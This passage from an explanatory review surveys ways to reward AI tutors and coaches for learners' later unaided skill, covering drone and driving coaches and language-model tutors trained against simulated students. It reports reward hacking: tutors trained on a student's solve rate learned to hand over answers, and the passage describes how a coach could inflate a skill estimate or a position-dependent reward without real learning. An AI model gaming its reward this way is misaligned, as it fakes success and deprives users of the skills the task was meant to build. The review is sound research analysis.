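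Rewarding single conversations is far harder. Of every 100 users with the fading assistant, 55 pass the probe, but about 50 would have passed with the ordinary one. A reward of 1 for each pass would mostly go to conversations with people who could already do the task or guessed well. The analyst also had dozens of conversations before her probe. If 50 of them contributed equally to the five-point rise, each added 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need about 3.9 million users in each group to detect an effect that small with one probe per user.

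Reinforcement learning can work with noisy rewards because the noise averages out over enough examples. But here, each example requires testing a person without the assistant after a delay. A developer can realistically find out whether one policy for giving help leaves thousands of users more capable than another, but can't tell from the same data which sessions taught a particular user something.

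### What general-purpose assistants lack

Developers of general-purpose assistants already have extensive usage records. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that these records mostly describe people using skills they already have (the "stock") and contain little about people acquiring skills ("formation"). She calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap". One dataset of more than four million conversations shows what tasks people brought and how they worked with the assistant, but not what they could do alone before or afterwards. Experiments measure that, but usually with at most about a thousand people.

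General-purpose assistants lack what Fan calls the "bridge", a link between a person's conversations with the assistant and their later unaided performance, including on new problems. Tutoring systems have had such links for decades because they set the problems and check the answers. Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of what students learned from any learning mode that companies have added to their assistants.

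Existing records are a poor substitute for testing users directly. Fan tried to link AI use to unaided performance with a public dataset of 181 university students' AI conversations and grades. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so she could not attribute the gap to AI.

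Her proposed study would measure students' unaided skill at the start, immediately after they use the AI, after a delay and on new problems. One part would be an experiment that randomly varies whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback on an attempt or an evaluation of it. She advises planning to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of participants. The five-point rise in the example above is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

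Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a slightly different gap. AI evaluations usually end with the assisted task, so they include no later measurement and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. They also suggest measuring more than skill, because a person can become more accurate on most cases while picking up a bias on others.

A bridge would need more personal data than most of the methods above, because it links what people typed to what they later failed to do. Fan therefore requires that students can refuse without an academic penalty, that researchers rather than the students' teachers hold the measurements, and that nobody uses them for important decisions about an individual. At the analyst's firm, the equivalent would be a rule that her manager never sees her probe results. Without that rule, she would have good reason to decline the probes or have another chatbot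 answer them.

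## How can a reward for unaided performance be written down?

A reward for unaided performance has to be a number that a program can calculate during training. The oldest candidates are test scores, which researchers have used to train programs that choose a student's next exercise. More exact definitions come from research on shared control, which blends a person's commands with a machine's, as in assisted driving. A driving simulator can score every second of a lap, and a learner can take an unaided test within minutes, so these researchers avoid many of the problems of measuring what an office worker will be able to do next month.

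### Tutoring programs trained on test gains

In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson tested a program that chose which German word a student should practise next. Its model of memory put each word in one of three states: unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Practice could move a word up, but a temporarily learned word could slip back to unlearned. The program's reward was 1 for each word permanently learned at the end, as measured by a delayed test. At each step, it chose the word most likely to become permanently learned with one more round of practice.

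This was already an independence reward, because it counted only what students could recall alone after a delay. Compared with random order, students did 108% better when the program chose the words and 53% better when they chose the words themselves.

Vocabulary suits this method because the words are nearly independent of one another, so the program can keep a small separate estimate for each. In a subject with connected topics, it is easier to score the whole course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, Bassen et al. rewarded a program with the difference between students' scores on a test after a course and a test before it. Other researchers use the normalised learning gain, which usually divides the improvement by the largest improvement the student could have made:

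Normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A student who goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has a normalised gain of 0.5, and so does one who goes from 80 to 90. If the reward were the simple difference in scores, the first student's progress would count three times as much, so training would favour whatever helps weaker students.

Either way, the program gets one number for a student's whole course and has to work out which of its many choices contributed to it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports that such methods often need records of more than 1,000 students' progress, which researchers typically collect by having a tutor choose at random among reasonable options. A test gain also leaves out how much work the course required and whether students dropped out. The scheduler in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive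 Scheduling of Educational Activities* compared well with two simpler methods when its designers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and the dropout rate together. A program that raised scores by setting far more exercises could do well on learning gains while giving students too much work and causing more of them to drop out.

A designer can get a faster reward by using an estimate of skill instead of a test. For example, a program could receive a reward of 1 whenever knowledge tracing put a student's mastery of a skill above 0.95. But a policy can push many estimates past 0.95 without teaching many skills. The standard estimate would pass 0.95 even if the analyst only pasted in finished queries from the assistant, so this reward would not train the assistant to stop supplying them.

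By the end of 2018, researchers had published about forty experiments that compared policies from reinforcement learning with simpler ways of ordering lessons, using real learners. The trained policy did significantly better than every alternative in just over half of them. Success depended heavily on the material:

- With separate items such as vocabulary, trained policies won in 11 of 14 experiments.
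- When the program chose between kinds of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, they won in 4 of 10. In another 4, they helped only the weaker students.
- When topics depended on one another, as in school mathematics, no experiment found a trained policy that beat all the alternatives.

The policies were often compared only with weak alternatives, such as random ordering. This was true of 71% of the experiments that found a benefit for at least some students and 35% of those that found none. Policies also tended to do better when researchers had built psychological theory into the model of the student, as Atkinson did with forgetting. Several of the unsuccessful policies had first done well in simulations that relied on a single model of the student. An assistant trained on simulated users could likewise do well in simulation and fail with real users.

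### Letting small mistakes stand

The simplest form of shared control takes a weighted average of two commands:

Executed command = α × expert's command + (1 − α) × learner's command

The expert is usually a program that already does the task well, and α sets the amount of help, from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.8 and a learner is approaching a bend. The expert would turn the steering wheel by 30 degrees, but the learner turns it by 10. The car responds as if the learner had turned it by 26 degrees and gets round the bend, so the learner may conclude that 10 degrees was enough. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of misattribution as a reason useful help can fail to teach.

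Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) introduced a method called Stochastic Q-Bumpers, which overrides the learner only when the learner's action is much worse than the expert's. To compare the two, it uses Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward one can expect after taking that action and then acting as well as possible. In the version that Srivastava and colleagues implemented, the program calculates:

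Gap = Q-value of the expert's action − Q-value of the learner's action

If the gap is below a threshold, the learner's action stands. Above the threshold, the program may replace it with the expert's action, and the probability of this is proportional to the gap. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 10 points and each point of the gap adds 1 percentage point to the probability. A slightly wide turn with a gap of 5 points always stands. The program replaces a 30-point mistake 30% of the time and a 90-point mistake 90% of the time.

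Learners therefore see the consequences of their small mistakes and occasionally of larger ones, while the program prevents most disasters. The help fades without a schedule, because the program overrides learners less often as their actions approach the expert's. However, the rule doesn't measure learning, since Q-values describe only how well the task will go. The method relies on learners improving once they can see what their own actions do.

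Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning with a high level of support in several domains, including a complex flight-control task. Srivastava and colleagues object that the method assumes a learner who works like Q-learning, an algorithm that revises its Q-values after each outcome, while people may learn quite differently. The method also needs accurate Q-values for the task, so someone must specify how much worse each possible action is than the best one.

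### Steering learners to where help matters most

Proximal State Nudging takes its name from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. Its designers wanted to lead learners into the situations where they could learn most. The program estimates the "learnability" of each state, such as a particular position and speed on a race track:

Learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

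If the learner would do about equally well either way, the program treats the state as too easy or too hard. It rescales the difference to a number between 0 and 1, considers several short paths that the learner could take next, and scores each one:

Score of a path = w₁ × average learnability of its states + w₂ × task reward

It then takes the first action of the path with the highest score. In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

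In an invented example, the fast line through a bend has a learnability of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, while a wider line has a learnability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.6. The fast line scores 0.55 and the wider line 0.70, so the program steers the learner toward the wider one. It also reduces help where learnability is high, by multiplying α by 1 minus the learnability. If α starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.64 on the fast line and to 0.16 on the wider line, where the learner therefore does most of the driving.

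The formula can identify states that are too hard for the learner only if the help is too weak for the learner to succeed in them. An expert with full control would do well almost everywhere, so the difference between aided and unaided performance would be largest where the learner was least able to succeed alone. Likewise, an AI assistant that writes whole queries would make the largest difference on the queries that the analyst is furthest from being able to write.

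In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a similar difference to choose what a racing driver should practise. Their method, Z-COACH, compares a student's assisted and unassisted driving on the parts of the track that require each skill, such as soft braking, then coaches the skill that improves most with assistance. In a study with 50 people, it led to better driving times and smoother driving than practising alone. Proximal State Nudging instead uses the difference to guide the car from moment to moment.

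The researchers first tested Proximal State Nudging on simulated students in Lunar Lander, a game in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. Each student was a learning algorithm, so the researchers could train many of them under identical conditions. After 300 attempts, students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better without help than students trained with Stochastic Q-Bumpers, with either of two other kinds of shared control, or with no help. They also crashed much less during training than students who had no help.

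The researchers then ran two driving-simulator studies, each with 30 people split evenly among three groups. One group practised with Proximal State Nudging, one with ordinary blended control at α = 0.8, and one alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising.

In the first study, participants tried to lap a two-mile race track as fast as possible. They drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. Lap times improved about five times as much with Proximal State Nudging as with blended control. But the people who practised alone improved their lap times the most, by a statistically significant margin. Compared with the Proximal State Nudging group, they had more than twice as many collisions during practice and ended up driving less smoothly and less like the expert.

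Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people who practised alone may have fixated on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. That may be true, but participants were told to drive as fast as possible, so lap time is the fairest measure of whether they learned what they were asked to learn. Comparing participants' driving with the expert's also favours Proximal State Nudging, because it guided its group towards points on experts' routes.

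In the second study, participants made two attempts at parallel parking alone, four practice attempts, two more alone, and then two from a starting angle they had not tried before. The group with Proximal State Nudging improved more in both speed and collisions than the other two groups, but the statistical evidence was strong mainly for the unfamiliar angle. At that angle, the group improved more than seven times as much as the group with blended control. A ratio like this can be very high just because the comparison group hardly improved, so it is a poor measure of the size of the benefit. Performance from an unfamiliar angle is still useful evidence, since drivers could not succeed just by repeating a practised movement. During practice, Proximal State Nudging led to fewer collisions than driving alone but more than blended control.

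In Lunar Lander, the program updated its estimates of learnability every 30 attempts as each student improved. For the driving studies, the researchers calculated the estimates in advance from other novices' driving and kept them fixed for the hour. The help therefore depended on the car's position, and on the race track also on its speed, but did not adapt to the student's progress. The driving studies tested whether novices benefit from being steered into instructive situations, so they provide little evidence about fading. The final tests took place in the same session, so they cannot show how long the benefits last.

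### The Value of Independence

Stochastic Q-Bumpers and Proximal State Nudging both try to leave room for learning, but neither rewards the program for what the learner can do alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, write down a reward that does. They describe coaching as a game between two players with different goals, which they call the Coaching Game. The learner wants to do the task well with whatever help is available. The coach, which is a program, gets a reward called the Value of Independence (VoI). This is the total reward the learner could expect from now on if the coach stopped helping:

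VoI = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), with no help from now on

Here r₀ is the task reward at this moment, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a learner is flying a drone through a series of gates, each gate is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. With help, she would pass three gates and then crash, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Without help, she would pass one gate and then crash, for a total of 1. Under a task-completion reward, the coach would receive 2.71, but the VoI is only 1. To increase the VoI, the coach has to make the learner better at flying alone.

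The VoI is counterfactual. It depends on an unaided flight that never takes place, because the coach goes on helping. In a simulator, a researcher could copy the drone and the simulated learner at every moment, switch off the help and run each copy many times, but this would take an enormous amount of computing. With a real person it is impossible, because nobody can fly the same moment both with and without help.

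The VoI also depends on where the drone is. A coach could raise it by leaving the drone lined up with the next gate, even if the learner had learned nothing. In their mathematical argument, Wang and colleagues therefore average the VoI over a fixed set of situations, such as the starting positions for unaided test laps, so that the average depends only on the learner's skill.

They then replace it with a reward that is easy to calculate:

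Coach's reward = skill now − skill one step earlier

Skill is a number from 0 for a complete novice to 1 for an expert. If it goes from 0.2 to 0.3, stays there for a step and then rises to 0.5, the rewards are 0.1, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.3, the total improvement. During training, the program has the exact skill value because the learner is simulated. With a real learner, the coach has to estimate it.

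### How the simulated learner learns

To train a coach this way, a researcher has to specify how a simulated learner behaves and improves. Wang and colleagues simulate learners by adding random variation to an expert program's actions. A novice's actions are almost completely random, while a skilled learner's stay close to the expert's. The coach blends the learner's commands with the expert's, choosing the amount of help separately for each control.

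Skill changes at random after successes and failures. A success is most likely to raise a novice's skill, while a failure is most likely to raise the skill of someone more advanced. Skill can also fall after a success, though this becomes less likely as it increases. If skill cannot fall, the probability of improvement is:

P(improve) = P(success) × P(improve after success) + P(failure) × P(improve after failure)

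The following invented numbers show how this leads to fading.

| Learner | P(improve after success) | P(improve after failure) | P(success): alone / with help | P(improve): alone / with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
| Advanced | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.11 / 0.06 |

Help more than doubles the novice's chance of improving but roughly halves the advanced learner's. A coach rewarded for increases in skill will therefore help the novice and leave the advanced learner alone. It cannot deliberately cause failures, because it can only move the learner's commands towards the expert's.

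The coach fades its help largely because of what the researchers assumed about learning. If they had assumed that advanced learners learn more from successes than from failures, training would have produced a coach that kept helping. They varied the probabilities between simulated learners so that the coach would not depend on one exact set of values, but they kept the same general pattern. They acknowledge that the simulated learners may not reflect the full variety of human learning. Training took only about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, with 4,096 simulations running at once.

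### What the proof establishes

Wang and colleagues prove that a coach that is better at increasing skill is also at least as good by averaged VoI. Suppose coach A is at least as likely as coach B to move a learner up from every level of skill. If both coaches' learners start at the same levels, coach A's learners are at least as likely to have reached any given level at any later time. Since more skilled learners do at least as well alone, the expected unaided performance of coach A's learners is at least as good as that of coach B's learners at every point, and therefore in total.

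The proof needs several assumptions:

- Average unaided performance never gets worse as skill increases.
- Coach A is at least as good as coach B at every level of skill.
- Skill rises one level at a time and never falls during a session.

The first condition is reasonable for drone racing, where skill is roughly the ability to fly alone. The second is demanding. If coach A is better with novices and coach B with advanced learners, the proof cannot be used to rank them, even if A's learners improve more on average. The third leaves out loss of skill, although the simulated learners used in training can get worse. Wang and colleagues note that covering this would require further conditions. An assistant for the analyst's experienced colleague would need them, because his skill may decline.

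The proof also assumes that the coach's reward depends on skill itself. If the reward came from a faulty estimate of skill, the coach could increase the estimate without increasing skill, and the proof would not rule this out.

### The drone-racing study

The researchers tested their coach with 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Participants steered a simulated racing drone through 12 gates arranged in a figure of eight, while the program controlled the thrust and pitch. They flew two laps alone, had about 40 minutes of coached practice, and then flew two more laps alone. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three coaches:

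- The new coach adjusted its help to the learner's estimated skill and the drone's situation.
- The fixed-fading coach gradually reduced its help over the session, following the same curve for everyone. It was an adaptation of a car-racing coach that Shen, Yu and colleagues had described in 2025.
- The minimal-intervention coach changed the learner's commands only as much as it needed to for safety and completion of the task. It was designed to assist, and did not try to teach.

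All three also gave the same kinds of spoken advice and visual cues. The new coach estimated the learner's skill at each gate separately, based on how long the learner took to pass it. After every three coached laps, the learner flew one without help, which gave the coach clearer evidence for its estimates. These test laps were a small burden in a 40-minute session. The coach gave novices more help than advanced learners and varied it sharply near the gates, where a mistake could cause a crash.

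| Coach | Reduction in lap time | p-value | Reduction in failures per lap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New coach | 27.9% | 0.005 | 3.52 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed fading | 11.3% | 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.027 |
| Minimal intervention | 6.2% | 0.62 | 1.11 | 0.38 |

Each p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if there were no real change. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05. People with the new coach clearly flew better at the end of the session than at the start.

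Direct comparisons between the groups found no statistically significant difference between the new coach and the other two (p = 0.09 to 0.16). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small groups and point out that all the differences favoured the new coach and were medium to large, at 0.60 to 0.76 standard deviations. Their explanation is plausible, because with 11 people in each group, only a very large difference was likely to show up. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.60 standard deviations requires about 44 people per group. The results make the new coach a promising candidate for a larger trial, but do not establish that it is better.

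The new drone coach did better than the one with fixed fading, which is consistent with the lesson on electrical circuits, where pupils scored higher with adaptive fading. But besides timing its fading differently, the new coach adjusted its help to the drone's position and to each control, and that alone could explain why it did better.

No group practised without a coach, so nobody can tell how much of the 27.9% improvement came from the coaching, if any. Some of the improvement must come from becoming familiar with the controls and the track. The omission is important because, in the car-racing study, people who practised alone improved their lap times more than those with Proximal State Nudging.

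### What a conversational assistant lacks

Wang and colleagues argue that their approach could be useful far beyond motor skills, and mention coding agents, which developers currently optimise for task performance. Srivastava and colleagues also suggest AI-assisted coding, where an assistant could vary its help by supplying a single word, a line or a whole function. The definition of VoI transfers easily. For the analyst, it would be the expected quality of her future queries if the assistant stopped helping today. Calculating it, or finding a suitable substitute, is difficult.

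Drone racing has an expert policy, a program that can choose an action at every moment. A language model can write the Monday query and might serve as the expert for that task. But an analyst's work also includes letters and plans, which can be good in many ways, and it is hard to measure how much worse one opening sentence is than another. Shared control also relies on averaging two commands. An assistant cannot average the analyst's half-written query with a finished one, so it must choose which parts to supply.

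Even a good expert may be a poor model for learners. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their expert program only for success in the race, it often flew fast but made turns that novices could not easily follow or imitate, so they had to add rewards for a steadier style. A language model that writes short, clever queries could likewise be hard for the analyst to follow or imitate.

The drone coach could also represent skill at each gate by a single number, but the analyst's skill has several parts. She may be good at filtering dates, bad at joining tables and unable to tell when a total is wrong. If her assistant made her better at filtering dates but worse at spotting wrong totals, a developer would need to weight these skills to decide whether she had improved overall. The weights would determine what the assistant taught her, and her work has no obvious equivalent of lap time for choosing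 them.

There is also no validated model of how people learn from conversations with an assistant. The drone simulation needed only successes and failures, which the simulator could detect. When an assistant explains a query, one user may study the explanation and another may paste in the code without reading it, and both get a correct list. A simulation that assumed explanations always teach would produce an assistant that explained everything at length. Some early tutoring policies had disappointing results because their designers relied on plausible but inaccurate models of students.

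A coach in a simulator can check its estimates quickly. If an assistant tested the analyst as often as the drone coach tested its learners, she would have to write her query alone every fourth Monday. The assistant would get only about a dozen results a year, each covering only the skills the query required. It could test her on smaller parts of the query more often, but would still get far too few results to train a policy on her alone. To reward individual conversations, developers would need a faster substitute for later performance, such as the success of a simulated student, which researchers have begun to use to train language-model tutors.

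## What do tutoring models learn when rewarded for a student's later success?

Researchers trained the drone coach on simulated pilots, and others have trained language-model tutors on simulated students. One language model plays the tutor and a second plays the student. After they talk, the student attempts a problem, and the tutor's reward depends on the result. The test comes seconds after the lesson instead of a month later, so a program can run thousands of lessons quickly. What the tutor learns depends on which problem the student attempts, what the student can see at the time, and how closely the simulated student resembles a person.

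### The training loop

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on mathematics problems that each have a single numerical answer. The simulated student could solve about 25% of the problems alone, and the model that became the tutor could solve about 66%. Training repeats four steps:

1. The tutor and student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. Either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor opens the conversation.
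2. The student then writes eight solutions to the same problem. The share of correct ones is the solve rate.
3. A third language model judges the conversation. One set of instructions asks about answer leakage, meaning that the tutor gave away the solution. Another asks whether the tutor's messages were short, natural and respectful. The judge considers each question twice, and the conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.
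4. The program calculates the reward and compares it with the rewards for seven other conversations about the same problem. It then adjusts the tutor to make the better conversations more likely.

The reward is:

Reward = solve rate + (P − 1) × λ

P is 1 if the conversation passes and 0 if it fails, and λ is a penalty the researchers choose. The reward is therefore the solve rate if the conversation passes, and the solve rate minus λ if it fails.

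In an invented example, suppose the student solves 90% of its attempts after the tutor states the answer and 60% after the tutor only asks questions. With no penalty, the average reward is 0.90 for stating the answer and 0.60 for asking questions. A penalty λ of 0.75 lowers the reward for stating the answer to 0.15, so training favours asking questions. A λ of 0.20 lowers it only to 0.70, so training still favours stating the answer. The penalty has to be larger than the increase in the student's success rate from being told the answer, which is 0.30 here but varies from problem to problem.

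A training run covered about 2,000 problems, or 16,000 conversations, and cost an estimated $400 in computing. Measuring the effect of a single conversation on real users could take millions of people, according to the earlier calculation for the analyst's probes.

### Why the tutor gave answers away

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor with several penalties and tested it on 500 new problems. The table shows how much the student's solve rate rose from its attempts before the conversation to those after.

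| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to solve the problem for the student. In one conversation, it worked through every case of an equation in its first message and put the final answer in a box. The tutor was rewarded for this because the student retried the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so copying counted as success. By the end, the student solved about 61% of problems, close to the 66% that the tutor's model could solve by itself before training, as one would expect if the student was mostly copying.

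For the analyst, the equivalent would be a test on writing the Monday query with the assistant's finished query on her screen, which she would pass every time. The solve rate in this experiment therefore measures assisted performance, even though the tutor gives no further help during the test. The judges' penalty discourages the most obvious way to raise the solve rate.

Higher penalties generally reduced leakage, but not at every step. With λ at 1.0 or more, a failed conversation can never receive a higher reward than one that passes, yet the tutor trained at 1.0 leaked more often than the one trained at 0.75. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, or the training judge may have missed leaks that the final test's judge, a different model, caught.

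The judges also did not check the mathematics. The paper presents one conversation, from the tutor trained with λ at 0.75, as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone using a calculator presses the square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9, and the student must find what the squaring key would have given. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor instead leads the student to 81 and congratulates them, though it had already stated that number as the correct answer one message earlier.

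The reward discourages this kind of lesson, since a wrong final answer earns nothing from the solve rate. But with a penalty above 1, it discourages leakage more, because a conversation that passes the judges and leaves the student with a wrong answer earns 0, while one that gives away the right answer earns less than 0.

### Testing on a new problem

The obvious remedy is to change the test. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), named after the problem of how much information to give a learner, sets three conditions for a reward meant to favour teaching.

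The student is tested on a problem it has not discussed with the tutor. To create these tests, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote each original problem with different numbers or a different story but kept the method of solution. For example, if the tutor has helped the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test asks for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so memorising the first does not help with the second. The researchers kept a rewritten problem only if Gemini, solving it again from scratch, reached the answer it had originally given, which left 8,671 pairs of original and rewritten problems.

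During the test, the student can see its own messages, but the program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "hidden". The student can use a method it wrote down itself, but it cannot look up the tutor's explanation. For the analyst, this would be like writing a query about suppliers with her own notes but without the assistant's replies.

Finally, a conversation gets a reward of −0.2, however well the student does afterwards, if the tutor states anything incorrect or hands over the solution. A language model judges each of these two conditions three times, and the majority decides. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had tried a similar rule with a fixed negative reward, but their judges did not check whether the tutor was correct.

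When a conversation passes and the student improves, the reward is based on the normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. Each score is the share of 16 attempts that are correct. If the score falls, the formula uses the difference between the two scores, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.25 counts as −0.25. The program also reduces positive rewards when the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

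Normalising magnifies small differences between students who start with high scores. One extra correct answer out of 16 counts as 0.08 for a student who starts at 0.25, but as 0.25 for one who starts at 0.75. The researchers limited this effect by rejecting new problems that the student could already solve more than 75% of the time.

### Telling still cost nothing

These changes to the test did not stop the tutor from giving solutions away. To see what each condition contributed, Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and removed one condition at a time. The last column shows how often an automatic scorer scored the tutor's message higher than the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a conversation.

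| Version of the training | Normalised gain on new problems | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No requirements on correctness or handover | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is misleadingly low because 27% of that version's messages reached the student empty and so could not leak anything. They were empty because the tutor had used up its allowance on private reasoning.

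The four gains are too close to tell apart, since each is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction. The simulated student did about as well on new problems when the tutor gave it the solution as when it had to work the solution out itself. Handing over solutions therefore had little effect on the reward, so training would not be expected to remove the habit unless a separate rule punished it.

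One reason is that the student can restate the tutor's method in its own message, which stays visible during the test. Another is that, as Macina and colleagues conclude, a good part of the improvement comes from the student's own attempts rather than from the tutor. Two other tutors gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations and still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

A deeper problem is that the conversation does not change the model that plays the student. It "learns" only by having its earlier messages available when it attempts the new problem. It cannot get into the habit of copying, lose confidence or forget the method by next week. In the Turkish school trial, students who could get complete answers from a chatbot did worse in the exam than students who had only a textbook. The simulated student shows no such harm, so the rule against handing over solutions had to come from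 the researchers' knowledge of how people learn.

The leakage rates in the two papers are not comparable. The tutor that leaked in 83% of conversations came from the earlier paper, where its penalised versions leaked in only 5% to 25%. The newer paper's training rules count a tutor as handing over the solution if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question. This much broader definition probably accounts for much of the difference. A developer who sets a limit on leakage therefore has to define what counts, because a stricter definition could make the same tutor's leakage rate several times higher.

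### Fading disappeared during training

Macina and colleagues used the same method for tutors with up to 27 billion parameters. Training raised the largest tutor's average normalised gain from 0.22 to 0.29, and it gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after. On one collection of teaching conversations, the automatic scorer rated its messages above the human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. On a second collection, that figure fell from 84% to 82%. The method's benefits were larger and more consistent for the small tutors, but the smallest had often sent empty messages before training, so part of its improvement may be that it learned to reply.

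In a further test, a language model rated how the tutors taught a different simulated student in situations taken from real lessons. Training raised the tutor's score for supporting the student's own thinking from 0.60 to 0.96 out of 1. But when the researchers gave the tutors the judge's criteria, the untrained version reached 0.90 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the trained tutor at 0.98. Such instructions can therefore achieve much of what the training does, at least for a capable model scored by an automatic judge.

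The reward did not specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show what the training setup favoured. The judge sorted the largest tutor's contributions into 13 types. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of contributions, and guiding questions from 23% to 41%. Explanations fell from 19% to 4%, and supplied answers from 16% to 2%. Both changes make sense because only what the student writes is available in the test, and the rules penalise giving away the solution.

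When the reward was based on the student's later performance without the tutor, the tutor's requests for the student to work independently fell to zero. The researchers class these requests as a form of fading, the technique tutors use to prepare students for working alone. They explain that the requests help over several problems, while each training conversation covers only one. The test follows immediately, whether or not the tutor has stepped back, so a tutor that asks the student to try something alone uses up a turn and gets no extra reward for it.

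The drone coach learned the opposite, because its simulated pilots practised many times and the advanced ones improved more after failures. In both cases, whether help faded depended on how the researchers set up the simulation, so neither result is evidence about whether fading helps people.

A longer training episode might bring fading back. For example, the tutor could teach the same student through five related problems, with a test on a sixth. Leaving the fourth problem to the student would then show the tutor what still needed work. But a simulated student that never changes would not become more fluent with practice, as people do, so the researchers would also have to simulate the effects of practice and forgetting. If they modeled those effects badly, the tutor would learn to fade its help at the wrong time.

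### The choice of simulated student

How well a tutor's reward measures good tutoring depends on how realistically the simulated student reacts. The student in the mathematics experiments was an ordinary language model, which makes real mistakes but not necessarily the ones a human learner would make. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained simulators on the records of real learners in chess, mathematics and English as a second language. They trained a base model for each subject on many people's records, then adapted copies of it to individuals.

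They judge a simulator by two standards. Behavioural fidelity measures how well it reproduces what a particular student did, including the mistakes. Guidance responsiveness measures how often it reaches the correct response after reading a tutor's advice. In chess, the results for 30 players were:

| Simulator | Predicts the player's actual move | Finds the best move after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on players' records | 52% | 91% |
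| GPT-5.4, told to imitate the player | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves but cannot read advice | 45% | 27% |

Only the first column tests how closely the simulator resembles a person, because it compares the simulator with that person's recorded moves. The chess records contain no tutoring, so for the second column the researchers had language models write the advice and used a chess engine's best move as the correct response. Nobody knows whether the player would have found that move after reading the same advice. A simulator that succeeds 91% of the time may be far easier to teach than the person it represents, and a tutor trained on it could get full reward for hints that would confuse a real player.

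Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor gives advice on a position where a real player made a mistake. The simulated student chooses a new move, and the engine scores how much better it is than the player's move. They compared this tutor with one whose simulated student was GPT-5.4 and with one that had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players rated advice from all three without knowing which tutor had written it.

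| Tutor's training | Advice with no seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 72% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained simulator as the student | 91% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the new simulator did best on every measure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, but the tutor's reward also had two extra parts. One reduced the reward when the advice misdescribed the board, such as by placing a piece on the wrong square. The other reduced it when the advice was not Socratic, meaning it did not teach through questions. When the program was certain that advice was not Socratic, the advice kept only 14% of its reward.

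These extra parts could account for the largest differences in the table. Checking descriptions of the board should reduce errors whichever simulator chooses the move. The players also rated personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, the style that the reward directly encouraged. The difference in the quality of guidance is harder to explain this way, but it was only 0.23 points between the two simulators. The researchers argue that the extra scores depend on their simulator because the scores use its internal calculations, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 does not expose. But they could have made the comparison fairer by applying the same two scores to the tutor's advice while GPT-5.4 chose the student's moves, or by leaving them out for both simulators.

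The chess reward has the same weakness as the first mathematics experiment. The student reconsiders the same position while it can still see the advice, so a tutor can earn a high reward by naming the move. The preference for questions discourages this, but the reward still measures assisted performance. Strong players rated the advice, but nobody measured whether it made anyone better at chess.

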